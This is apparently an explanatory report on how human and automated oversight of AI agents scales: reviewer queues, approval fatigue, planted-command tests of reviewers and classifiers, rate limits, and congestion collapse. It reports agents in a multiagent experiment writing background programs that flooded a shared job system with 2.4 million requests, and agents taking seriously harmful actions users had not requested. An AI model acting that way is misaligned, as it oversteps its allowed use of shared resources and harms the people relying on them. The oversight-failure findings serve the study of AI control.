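Utilisation is the rate at which requests arrive divided by the rate at which the reviewer can handle them. Ten agents together send 20 requests an hour and the reviewer can handle 30, so utilisation is 20/30, or 67%. In the simplest standard model of a queue, both arrivals and handling times are random, and the mean time from request to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. For ten agents that is 1/(30 − 20) of an hour, or 6 minutes.

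| Agents | Requests an hour | Utilisation | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 33% | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 14 | 28 | 93% | 30 minutes |
| 15 | 30 | 100% | Grows without bound |

Going from one agent to ten adds about four minutes to the delay, and the next four agents add 24, so a manager who adds agents one at a time gets little warning. The delay rises this suddenly because a reviewer can't use idle time to work on requests that haven't arrived, so only spare capacity can clear a burst. With ten agents, the reviewer can handle ten more requests an hour than arrive, so five extra requests take about half an hour to clear. With fourteen agents, the margin is two an hour, and the same five take two and a half hours.

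The queue grows without limit only if agents keep raising requests while they wait. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't be longer than the number of agents. But thirty such agents would spend about half their time waiting, so the company would get the work of about fifteen.

Two reviewers who share one queue would answer requests from 28 agents in about 16 minutes on average, compared with 30 minutes if each looked after fourteen, because either can help when the other is busy. Sharing a queue doesn't raise the limit of fifteen agents per reviewer.

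Review can fail well below that ceiling if answers come too late. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, compares the expected wait for an answer with how long the action will remain easy to undo. If the wait is longer, the company has to add reviewers, send them fewer requests or block that kind of action. When no reviewer can respond in time, the design treats the request as denied.

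### When every agent asks at once

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which is often false for agents that share an environment. If a server fails and each of fourteen agents raises one extra request, the reviewer needs about seven hours to clear the extra requests. With ten agents, the reviewer would need an hour.

Something similar happened to the robotaxi company Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars don't run on the kind of agent discussed so far, but they too sometimes ask staff for confirmation before treating a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the late answers added to the congestion. According to the county's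 transportation authority (SFCTA), over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo came close to describing a silent assumption when it explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now changing them "to match our current scale". The practice had worked in smaller outages. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't work out how close it normally runs to its limit.

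The case also shows a weakness in treating silence as a refusal, because a car that stays still in traffic while it waits for an answer does harm. An agent that gets no answer can safely hold off on deleting a database, but stopping halfway through moving one is less safe.

### Reviewers speed up before the queue grows

The example assumes that the reviewer's average stays at two minutes per request. A real reviewer can start taking 30 seconds, which raises capacity to 120 requests an hour, enough for just under 60 agents. The queue then stays short. Because review quality usually drops before the queue grows, a short queue is poor evidence that review is working.

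Reviewers who rush aren't always being careless, because each extra minute on one request delays every request behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI output, finds that checking more carefully is not necessarily rational when reviewers' attention is scarce.

Reviewers also miss errors because of approval fatigue and automation bias. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of individual actions as "already showing strain", and notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both consider this fatigue a core vulnerability. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect even the first request, so reducing the number of requests won't necessarily prevent it.

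Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do.

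### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't checking, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. It doesn't prove that they trust the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Finding out whether people are checking requires showing them a command they should refuse.

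Anthropic tested how often people block dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring, and approving the command did no damage. They blocked it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a language-model classifier judges whether actions are safe instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

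The decline fits approval fatigue, but the early figure matters more. Testers missed about 83% of the commands before they had much reason to be tired, so on these numbers, even short sessions would give a company weak protection. Testers also added little to the classifier, blocking six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. They would have blocked about 16 if human and machine errors had been independent.

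Working developers may do better than these testers, who had no code of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish quickly. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures for early and late in a session come from different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this experiment either, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product and says that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts.

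Its evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

An independent study had better results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The study took about eleven minutes, the prompts were in plain language, and more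 than a third of the actions were ones to refuse. The measure is not quite the same as Anthropic's, since some participants may have welcomed the unrequested actions. Of the 34 who reviewed every action, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents submitted to public software projects over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents may have improved during that time, which would partly justify the higher approval rate.

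The median delay before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is one possible reason. Delay and quality may have worsened together here, perhaps because a code reviewer can leave a request until the next day. Someone using a coding agent has to answer before the agent continues. Tired reviewers may be hard to identify from their comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same data, reports a median comment length of only 11 words, which is little text for many measures of wording to be based on.

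### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have had this problem for decades. Devices in adult intensive care units set off roughly 820 alarms per patient per day, and over 80% of them need no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and timed their responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded while the nurses were out of the room (*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*). In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes if the patient's monitors had produced fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes across the same range. The study was too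 small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were, so alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation.

Time on duty may matter too. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that in Bonafide's later research, response times increased by 15% with every hour of a nurse's shift. If that compounds, they triple over eight hours. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that fewer than 1% of the alarms in that study called for any action.

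Research on how clinicians respond to on-screen reminders complicates the idea that people just wear out. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners responded to reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to follow a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance was also lower for reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to follow reminders, and responses to new reminders didn't decline over the following months.

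Repetitive and uninformative requests do more harm than a long working day if agents' reviewers are similar. Fifty agents on similar tasks are likely to produce many near-identical requests. A company could combine those into one decision to save reviewers' attention, but a wrong answer would then apply to all of them.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If attention runs out, sending a reviewer more requests can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, demonstrates this in a simulation. A program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, lets the low scorers run and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on how many requests have come before:

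r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional request. Reliability is 50% at the 50th request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

The program can escalate too few actions and let dangerous ones run without review, or escalate so many harmless ones that they use up the attention the reviewer needs for later dangerous ones. With a capacity of 25, the best choice was to escalate 64% of actions, which still let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the program escalated everything. Doubling the capacity to 50 while still escalating everything lowered the 57% to 39%, so in this model doubling the capacity helped slightly more than choosing the best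 escalation rate.

No people took part in this simulation. Turan chose the formula instead of fitting it to real reviewers, and says the result follows from it. The simulated reviewer never takes a break and starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on. Turan also deliberately picked hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work. The simulation is good evidence that escalating more isn't automatically safer, but its 64% figure doesn't show how much a real company should escalate.

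### Ways to raise the limit

Sorting requests by risk is the most direct remedy. If software settles 90% of requests and the reviewer gets the other 10%, the ceiling in the queueing example rises from 15 agents to 150. But the remaining requests are the difficult ones, and if each takes six minutes instead of two, the ceiling is 50. The delay will still rise just as suddenly near the new ceiling.

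Sorting also requires agreement about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. It labelled 87 safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 safe as the cautious one. The right cut-off may also change as the queue grows. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a human review centre in which the penalty for delay rises faster and faster as the queue lengthens, so a doubtful case may be worth a person's time when the queue is empty but not when twenty others are ahead of it.

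Fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the group that reviewed all 18 actions, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them, and they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far.

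People may be better at reviewing larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them and 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but they still suggest that people read the plans. An agent can depart from an approved plan, so plan review works best alongside firm limits on what the agent can do.

A second approach is to limit the reviewer's load. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping total review time, for example at 100 hours a week for a team, so that reviewers never have to rush to keep up. If the reviewer in the example can concentrate for four hours of an eight-hour day, they can handle 120 requests. Each agent raises 16 a day, so the limit is seven agents instead of fifteen. If attention fails after 50 requests, as Anthropic's figures may indicate, the limit is three. Requests above the cap still have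 to wait or go elsewhere, and *Flow-by-Flow* warns that a separate route for them can also develop a queue.

To set the cap, a company needs to know the workload at which its reviewers start to miss errors. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among real requests and comparing the share that reviewers catch under normal load with the share they catch when they have enough time. But it takes a long time to measure an individual reviewer this way. If someone catches 10 out of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Pooling results across a team gives a usable estimate sooner, but it can hide one person who approves everything.

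Better tools let people supervise more agents but may leave them less familiar with the work. In a trial with 16 developers, *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for running several coding agents at once. Participants finished more tasks, ran more agents and needed less effort to track them, but some felt that they knew the code less well. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of effect an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the idea to agents and recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and adding pauses that make them think. However, pauses that added 30 seconds to each request would lower the ceiling in the example from fifteen agents to twelve.

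Automated review is the only one of these remedies that can scale with the number of agents. A company can run as many copies of a classifier as it needs, and fatigue doesn't affect them. Classifiers can also improve. After two weeks of work with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's classifier missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks, down from 12%. A reviewer built on the same model as the agents may miss the same problems they do, but by Anthropic's figures the classifier is far better than a person clicking through prompts.

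The classifier is not clearly better than a careful person. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

False alarms can also send work back to people. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in those tests. If a thousand agents each take 500 actions a day, that is 2,000 wrong blocks a day. Claude normally looks for another route after a block, but it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If 5% of the wrong blocks led to a manual approval request, people would get 100 needless requests a day.

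If the miss rate stays constant, more dangerous commands get through as the number of agents grows. Suppose each agent attempts one dangerous command a month. At the classifier's 11% miss rate in the August experiment, about one would get through each month with ten agents and about 110 with a thousand. People who performed like Anthropic's testers would let through about 864 of that thousand, so the classifier is a large improvement. But to let through only one a month with a thousand agents, it could miss only one dangerous command in a thousand.

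## Do limits on each agent keep the total load safe?

Human approval weakens as requests pile up, because people get tired. A rate limit doesn't have that problem, since software enforces it and treats the millionth request exactly like the first. One common kind is the token bucket, which works like this for each account:

1. The account has a bucket that holds up to 60 tokens and starts full.
2. The service adds one token a second until the bucket is full again.
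3. Each request uses up one token.
4. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses further requests or makes them wait.

Over a day, the account can average about 60 requests a minute. It can go faster for a short time because an idle account saves up tokens. In t seconds it can make at most 60 + t requests, or 120 in the first minute. Services allow these bursts because an agent that starts a task may need twenty files at once and then nothing for ten minutes.

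Suppose a service can handle 30,000 requests a minute and has 10,000 agents as customers. Each agent may make 60 requests a minute but averages 3, so together they normally use all of the service's capacity. Then one event, such as a price change that they all respond to, leads every agent to make its full 60 requests. Demand rises to 600,000 requests a minute, 20 times capacity, even though no agent has exceeded its limit. If each agent had also saved up 60 unused requests, as a token bucket can allow, the first minute could bring 1.2 million.

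A limit of L requests per agent guarantees a safe total for N agents only while N × L is no more than the capacity K. Here, that allows at most 500 agents. With more than 500, the service relies on most agents using less than their limit.

This is often a reasonable bet. If the 10,000 agents act independently, random variation will usually move the total by only a few hundred requests a minute, and a service built for 31,000 would almost never be overloaded. A limit of 3 a minute would make the total safe, but it would stop an agent from fetching its twenty files even when the service is nearly idle. The bet fails when agents react to the same event, which copies of one model are especially likely to do.

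The overload can also last much longer than the event. Suppose ordinary demand is 20,000 requests a minute and the surge lasts one minute. The service handles 30,000 of the 600,000 requests in that minute. It then has room for 10,000 extra requests a minute, so the other 570,000 take 57 minutes to clear if the agents wait without resending them. If the agents do resend them, the service may not recover at all.

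### The congestion collapse of 1986

The early internet had this problem with packets, the small blocks in which data travels. The receiver acknowledges each packet. If the sender's timer runs out before the acknowledgement arrives, the sender resends the packet. This is a good safeguard against lost data on a quiet network.

Resending packets can make congestion worse on a busy network, as Nagle (1984) warned in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*. A sudden load makes packets queue at the gateways that join networks. The round trip then takes longer than the senders' timers allow, so they resend packets that are still in the queue. The copies lengthen the queue, which causes more timeouts. Eventually every packet crosses the network several times and little useful data gets through, a condition Nagle called congestion collapse.

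Nagle's team at Ford Aerospace deliberately pushed their own network into this collapse and saw that it didn't clear by itself. Adding memory to the gateways would delay the collapse but make it worse, because a longer queue holds more duplicates. Few people had noticed the danger because most network users were on the ARPANET, the American research network, which had so much spare capacity that they didn't have to consider what the retransmission rule would do without it.

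In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A 2,000-character page that had taken half a second to send would have taken nearly seven minutes. According to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, the internet had only about 10,000 users then.

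*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced much of the congestion to the timers that senders used to decide when to retransmit a packet. The standard suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time. But as utilisation ρ rises, both the average delay and its variation grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ). Jacobson calculated that the suggested timer could adapt to loads of at most 30%. At 75%, the load during one ARPANET collapse, round-trip times could vary by a factor of sixteen. Senders therefore retransmitted packets that were only late, which made the congestion worse.

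### The cure

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels changed how the senders behaved, not the network itself. Their guiding principle was that a sender with a full set of packets in transit should send a new one only when an old one has left the network.

The first change was a better timer. It tracks the average round-trip time, A, and the typical deviation from it, D, and sets the wait to A + 2D. If the average is one second and the deviation is 0.1 seconds, the sender waits 1.2 seconds. If the deviation rises to 0.8 seconds, the sender waits 2.6 seconds. Under the old rule, the sender would have waited two seconds in both cases, which is longer than necessary in the first and too short in the second.

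If a retransmission also fails, the sender uses backoff: it waits longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, four and eight. The waits have to grow exponentially. Jacobson noted that in theory even exponential backoff doesn't guarantee stability with an infinite number of users, but judged it "good enough" in practice. Backoff works better if each sender adds some randomness to its waits, because 10,000 agents that all wait exactly four seconds will retry at the same time.

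Under slow start, the sender on a new connection begins with one packet in transit and adds one for each acknowledgement, so the number in transit doubles with every round trip. Before slow start, a computer on a fast local network could begin with a burst of eight packets at 200 times the speed of the long-distance link ahead.

The last part is additive increase with multiplicative decrease. While no packets are lost, the sender raises its limit on packets in transit by one each round trip. The increase is gradual because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover. When a packet is lost, the sender halves the limit, because damage in transit is rare and a loss almost always means congestion. A sender with a limit of 16 packets would drop to 8 and need about eight round trips to get back to 16.

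Jacobson tested congestion avoidance by having four pairs of machines send data over one shared link. Retransmissions made up 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent without it and 89 of the 8,281 sent with it.

A token bucket gives each agent the same allowance however busy the service is, whereas Jacobson's senders adjust to one another without knowing how many there are. If a link has room for 100 packets in transit, five similar senders settle at around 20 each, and ten at around 10. But a sender can't have less than one packet in transit while it is sending. With 1,000 senders, one packet each is ten times what the link has room for, and only backoff can reduce the load further.

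Later designs let senders slow down before any packets are lost. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes how TCP Vegas, introduced in 1994, did this by treating rising delay as a sign of congestion. A service for agents could similarly report its queue length with every answer instead of waiting until it has to refuse requests.

### What happens when some senders don't slow down

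Congestion control works only if nearly every sender uses it. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1999) says that the internet was "no longer a small, closely knit user community" and that it was impractical to rely on every developer to include congestion control.

In one simulation, three connections that slowed down when packets got lost shared a link with one sender that didn't. As that sender transmitted more, the other three slowed further and it took the capacity they gave up, so a sender could gain capacity by ignoring packet loss.

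Limiting each sender to an equal share solved the problem when there was only one offender. It worked less well in a simulation with one well-behaved connection and three senders that never slowed down. After crossing the shared link, those three senders' packets reached a link with only 9% of the shared link's capacity, where the router discarded most of them. Equal shares raised useful traffic on the shared link from 10% to 35% of the maximum, because the well-behaved connection kept its quarter and the later link let through about another 9%. By the same arithmetic, nine such senders would leave about 19%, although each would use only a tenth of the shared link. Floyd and Fall concluded that a very large number of small senders without congestion control could cause a collapse regardless of how routers divide capacity.

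Floyd and Fall proposed that routers look for heavy senders that don't react to congestion and restrict them. In one possible test, a sender fails if its losses more than quadruple but its sending rate falls by less than 10%. A service could test agents the same way, by refusing more of their requests and seeing which agents slow down. But they designed these checks to catch a few offenders among many senders that comply. If most senders ignored congestion, the only effective substitute would be to reserve capacity in advance and keep out any traffic without a reservation.

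Congestion control still operates beneath most web traffic, but it doesn't determine how many requests a program makes. *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet* compares the old duplicate packets to the ones people cause by pressing their browser's "Reload" button. An agent running a script can keep repeating requests for hours, long after a person would have got bored of reloading.

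### Outages that outlast their cause

Companies that run large online services call this pattern a metastable failure, a term from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021). A brief fault, called the trigger, overloads a service, and the service's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) praised the work but thought it overstated how new the idea was, since control engineers and hospitals know similar problems well.

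Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, and each agent starts a new request every ten seconds. If a request takes too long, the agent gives up and tries again, up to three times. The service gets no signal when an agent gives up, so it keeps working on old requests. With 8,000 agents, it gets 800 requests a second, which is within its capacity. Then a short fault makes the wait longer than the agents' time limit. Every request now times out, so agents send each one four times, and 3,200 arrive each second. Even after engineers repair the fault, the service spends all its capacity on requests that agents have abandoned, and the queue keeps growing.

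With 2,000 agents, the retries would bring the load to only 800 a second, so the queue would shrink and the service would recover. The turning point is 2,500 agents. Between 2,500 and 10,000 agents, the service works normally until something goes wrong, and then it does not recover. Bronson and colleagues call this the vulnerable state.

The retries are a sensible safeguard for a single agent, because most failed requests succeed the second time. They become more dangerous when several layers of software each retry. If an agent, its tool and the service behind the tool each make up to four attempts, one task can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. One remedy is to cap retries at a share of normal traffic. A 10% cap would raise the turning point in the example from 2,500 agents to about 9,100. An agent also adds less load if it waits for each request to succeed or fail for good before starting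 another.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a search of hundreds of public incident reports, which found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were metastable. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by refusing requests. Public reports mostly cover serious outages, so these figures don't show how common metastable failures are among smaller ones. Some reports were also too vague for Huang and colleagues to be certain.

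An AWS outage in October 2025 followed the same pattern. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began at 11:48 PM on 19 October, when a software bug erased the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One of these services manages the physical machines that host customers' virtual servers. It renews a lease, a kind of temporary registration, with each machine every few minutes, and it can't start new virtual servers on a machine that has no lease. While the database was unreachable, leases began to expire.

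Engineers restored the database's addresses at 2:25 AM. The manager then had to renew leases with so many machines that its attempts timed out, and each timeout put another attempt in the queue. It was making no progress, a state that AWS calls "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several other repairs first. At 4:14 AM, they restricted incoming work and began restarting the manager's computers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM, three hours after the original fault was fixed, every machine had a lease again.

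Language-model agents did not cause this outage. AWS already tested its systems at scale and is now adding tests of how the lease manager recovers. Operators can also look for the danger in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulations and imitation services to predict which conditions make a service vulnerable.

### Agents in a job queue

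Agents can cause similar overload on purpose, as a way of competing. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that each sent the system up to 30 job requests a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Ten programs sending 30 requests a second each would reach that total in a little over two hours.

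If a place in the queue opens at a random moment, a program that checks 30 times a second will nearly always get it before one that checks once a second. When every agent checks 30 times a second, none has an advantage over the others, but they all still generate the extra traffic. A fixed rate limit would reduce the traffic, but each agent would still have a reason to use its full allowance.

The experiment is weaker evidence of congestion collapse than it appears from the numbers. Anthropic describes one run and doesn't give the number of agents or how many jobs the system could have accepted. If the system had room for only 117 jobs, the agents wasted millions of requests without losing any jobs. Showing congestion collapse would require evidence that accepted jobs fell as requests rose. The run does show that agents can choose a strategy that ignores the total load, even when nobody has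 told them to flood anything.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions, their motivations and the model. Removing the reward for asking often may be more reliable. If the system gave each job a numbered place in line and told the agent when its turn came, the agent would gain nothing by asking 30 times a second.

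### Polite crawlers

Crawlers can overload a website without competing with each other. Suppose a site has 100,000 pages, of which 1,000 change each day, and 20 crawlers each fetch every page daily. Each crawler makes just over one request a second, which is within many per-visitor limits. Together they make two million requests a day, 99% of them for pages that haven't changed since the crawler's last visit.

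Those requests, like the duplicate packets of 1986, use capacity to deliver something the receiver already has. Weiss and colleagues say that indiscriminate crawling strains publishers' bandwidth and wastes AI companies' computing power. Their employer, Cloudflare, is working on signals that tell crawlers which pages have changed. In the example, perfect signals would cut the crawlers' requests from two million a day to 20,000 without blocking anyone.

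### Two papers a month

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for journal review, has recently tried a limit on each person. Its volunteer moderators used to restrict anyone who submitted far more than a person could plausibly write. As Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains, AI tools have made that practical limit uncertain. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter led to almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month as a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation.

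The cap protects the moderators' time. 闻乐 (2026) reports that a rejected paper still uses up one of the two places, because somebody had to check it. Since 2024, arXiv has also allowed each submitter at most three active submissions at once.

Submissions to arXiv rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). With a cap of two papers per person each month, only about 21,000 people could submit that many. If 40,000 people each used their full allowance, arXiv would get 80,000 papers a month without anyone exceeding the cap.

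One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the cap failed. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years they grew by an average of nearly 3% a month, so October's count might have been higher without the cap. But growth varies from month to month, and some people may not have known about the new rule in time to change their plans. A better test would compare how many papers the most frequent submitters posted before and after the cap, including papers that a co-author submitted for them.

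The submitters are also people, even when AI helped to write their papers. Each is responsible for an account and has a reputation to lose, which makes them easier to limit than agents. But telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy and academic life, points out that the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them.

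### What counts as one agent?

The effect of a per-agent limit depends on what the service counts as an agent. If a service allows 60 requests a minute per account, a company that runs 50 agents through one account gets just over one request a minute for each agent. A person who opens ten accounts for a single agent gets 600 requests a minute. Moltbook had 88 registered agents for every human owner, so a limit per registration could have allowed the average owner 88 times as much as an equal limit per person.

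Floyd and Fall had the same difficulty deciding what a router should count as one sender. Whether it gives an equal share to each connection or to each pair of computers, adding more of them can cause a collapse. Counting larger units makes the limit harder to avoid but also less fair, since a university and a single student might get the same share.

Agents make this harder because, as Anthropic notes, anyone can copy one. If every copy gets its own full bucket, an agent with ten sub-agents can make eleven times as many requests, and it may start them just to finish sooner. A company can prevent this by making sub-agents share their parent's bucket, so that all eleven together are limited to 60 requests a minute. Someone could still get more buckets by opening separate accounts, so a service would also need some way to tell who is behind each agent.

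A price per request avoids part of the problem, because ten accounts that make 600 requests in total pay the same as one account that makes 600. But prices favour whoever can pay, and they don't guarantee that there will be enough capacity when everybody wants it. Floyd and Fall thought relying on financial incentives alone would be a "risky gamble", since network providers might not add capacity or find suitable prices fast enough.

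### Limiting the total

An aggregate limit caps the total load regardless of how many agents or accounts there are. In the opening example, the service could add a shared bucket that gains 30,000 tokens a minute and require every request to take a token from it as well as from the agent's own bucket. The service would then accept no more than about 30,000 requests a minute, apart from any burst it allows.

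The service still has to process the requests it refuses. If refusing a request takes a hundredth as much work as answering one, the service can answer about 24,000 of the 600,000 requests that arrive in the surge. If refusing takes a twentieth as much work, the refusals use up its entire capacity and it answers none. So the check that decides whether to refuse a request has to take very little work and run before any heavy processing, and refused agents have to wait before trying again.

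A shared bucket can also be unfair, because the agents that ask most often are likely to get most of the tokens. The service could instead divide its capacity equally among active agents. Each would get 60 requests a minute if there were 500 agents, and 3 if there were 10,000. But an owner who split one agent into ten would get nearly ten times the share, so the service needs a good way of counting agents to be fair, though not to limit the total.

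Sometimes the service should favour urgent requests instead of sharing capacity equally. During the October 2025 outage, AWS slowed background jobs on Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, to keep capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. But an agent could mark everything it sends as urgent, so the service would have to judge urgency itself or charge more for urgent requests.

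The safe total can also change from minute to minute. A limit of 30,000 is too high if half of the servers have failed. The AWS systems that spread network settings to servers had also fallen behind, and after the outage AWS said it would base their limit on the length of their queue. Such a system accepts less new work as its queue grows, whether the cause is too many requests or too few working machines.

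## What do flash crashes show about fast agents reacting to each other?

An aggregate limit caps the load that agents put on a service, but it doesn't control how they react to each other. On 6 May 2010, trading programs that each kept to their own rules helped push US share prices down by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes. Prices recovered nearly all of that loss in roughly the next 15 minutes. Economists call such a very fast, deep fall and quick recovery a flash crash.

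Heavy message traffic doesn't seem to explain the 2010 flash crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) compared the afternoon of the crash with that of 9 August 2011, when the main futures exchange handled a record number of messages in a similarly nervous market. Prices moved similarly on both afternoons, but the second had no sudden plunge.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

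The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Fund managers can sell E-minis to limit their losses if the shares they own fall. Bad news from Europe had already unsettled the market when a mutual fund group, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

Times below are in New York time. Most entries come from a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the report at length in another paper called *The Flash Crash*.

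| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| About 2:41 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, for a net change in their holdings of about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and E-mini trading pauses |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
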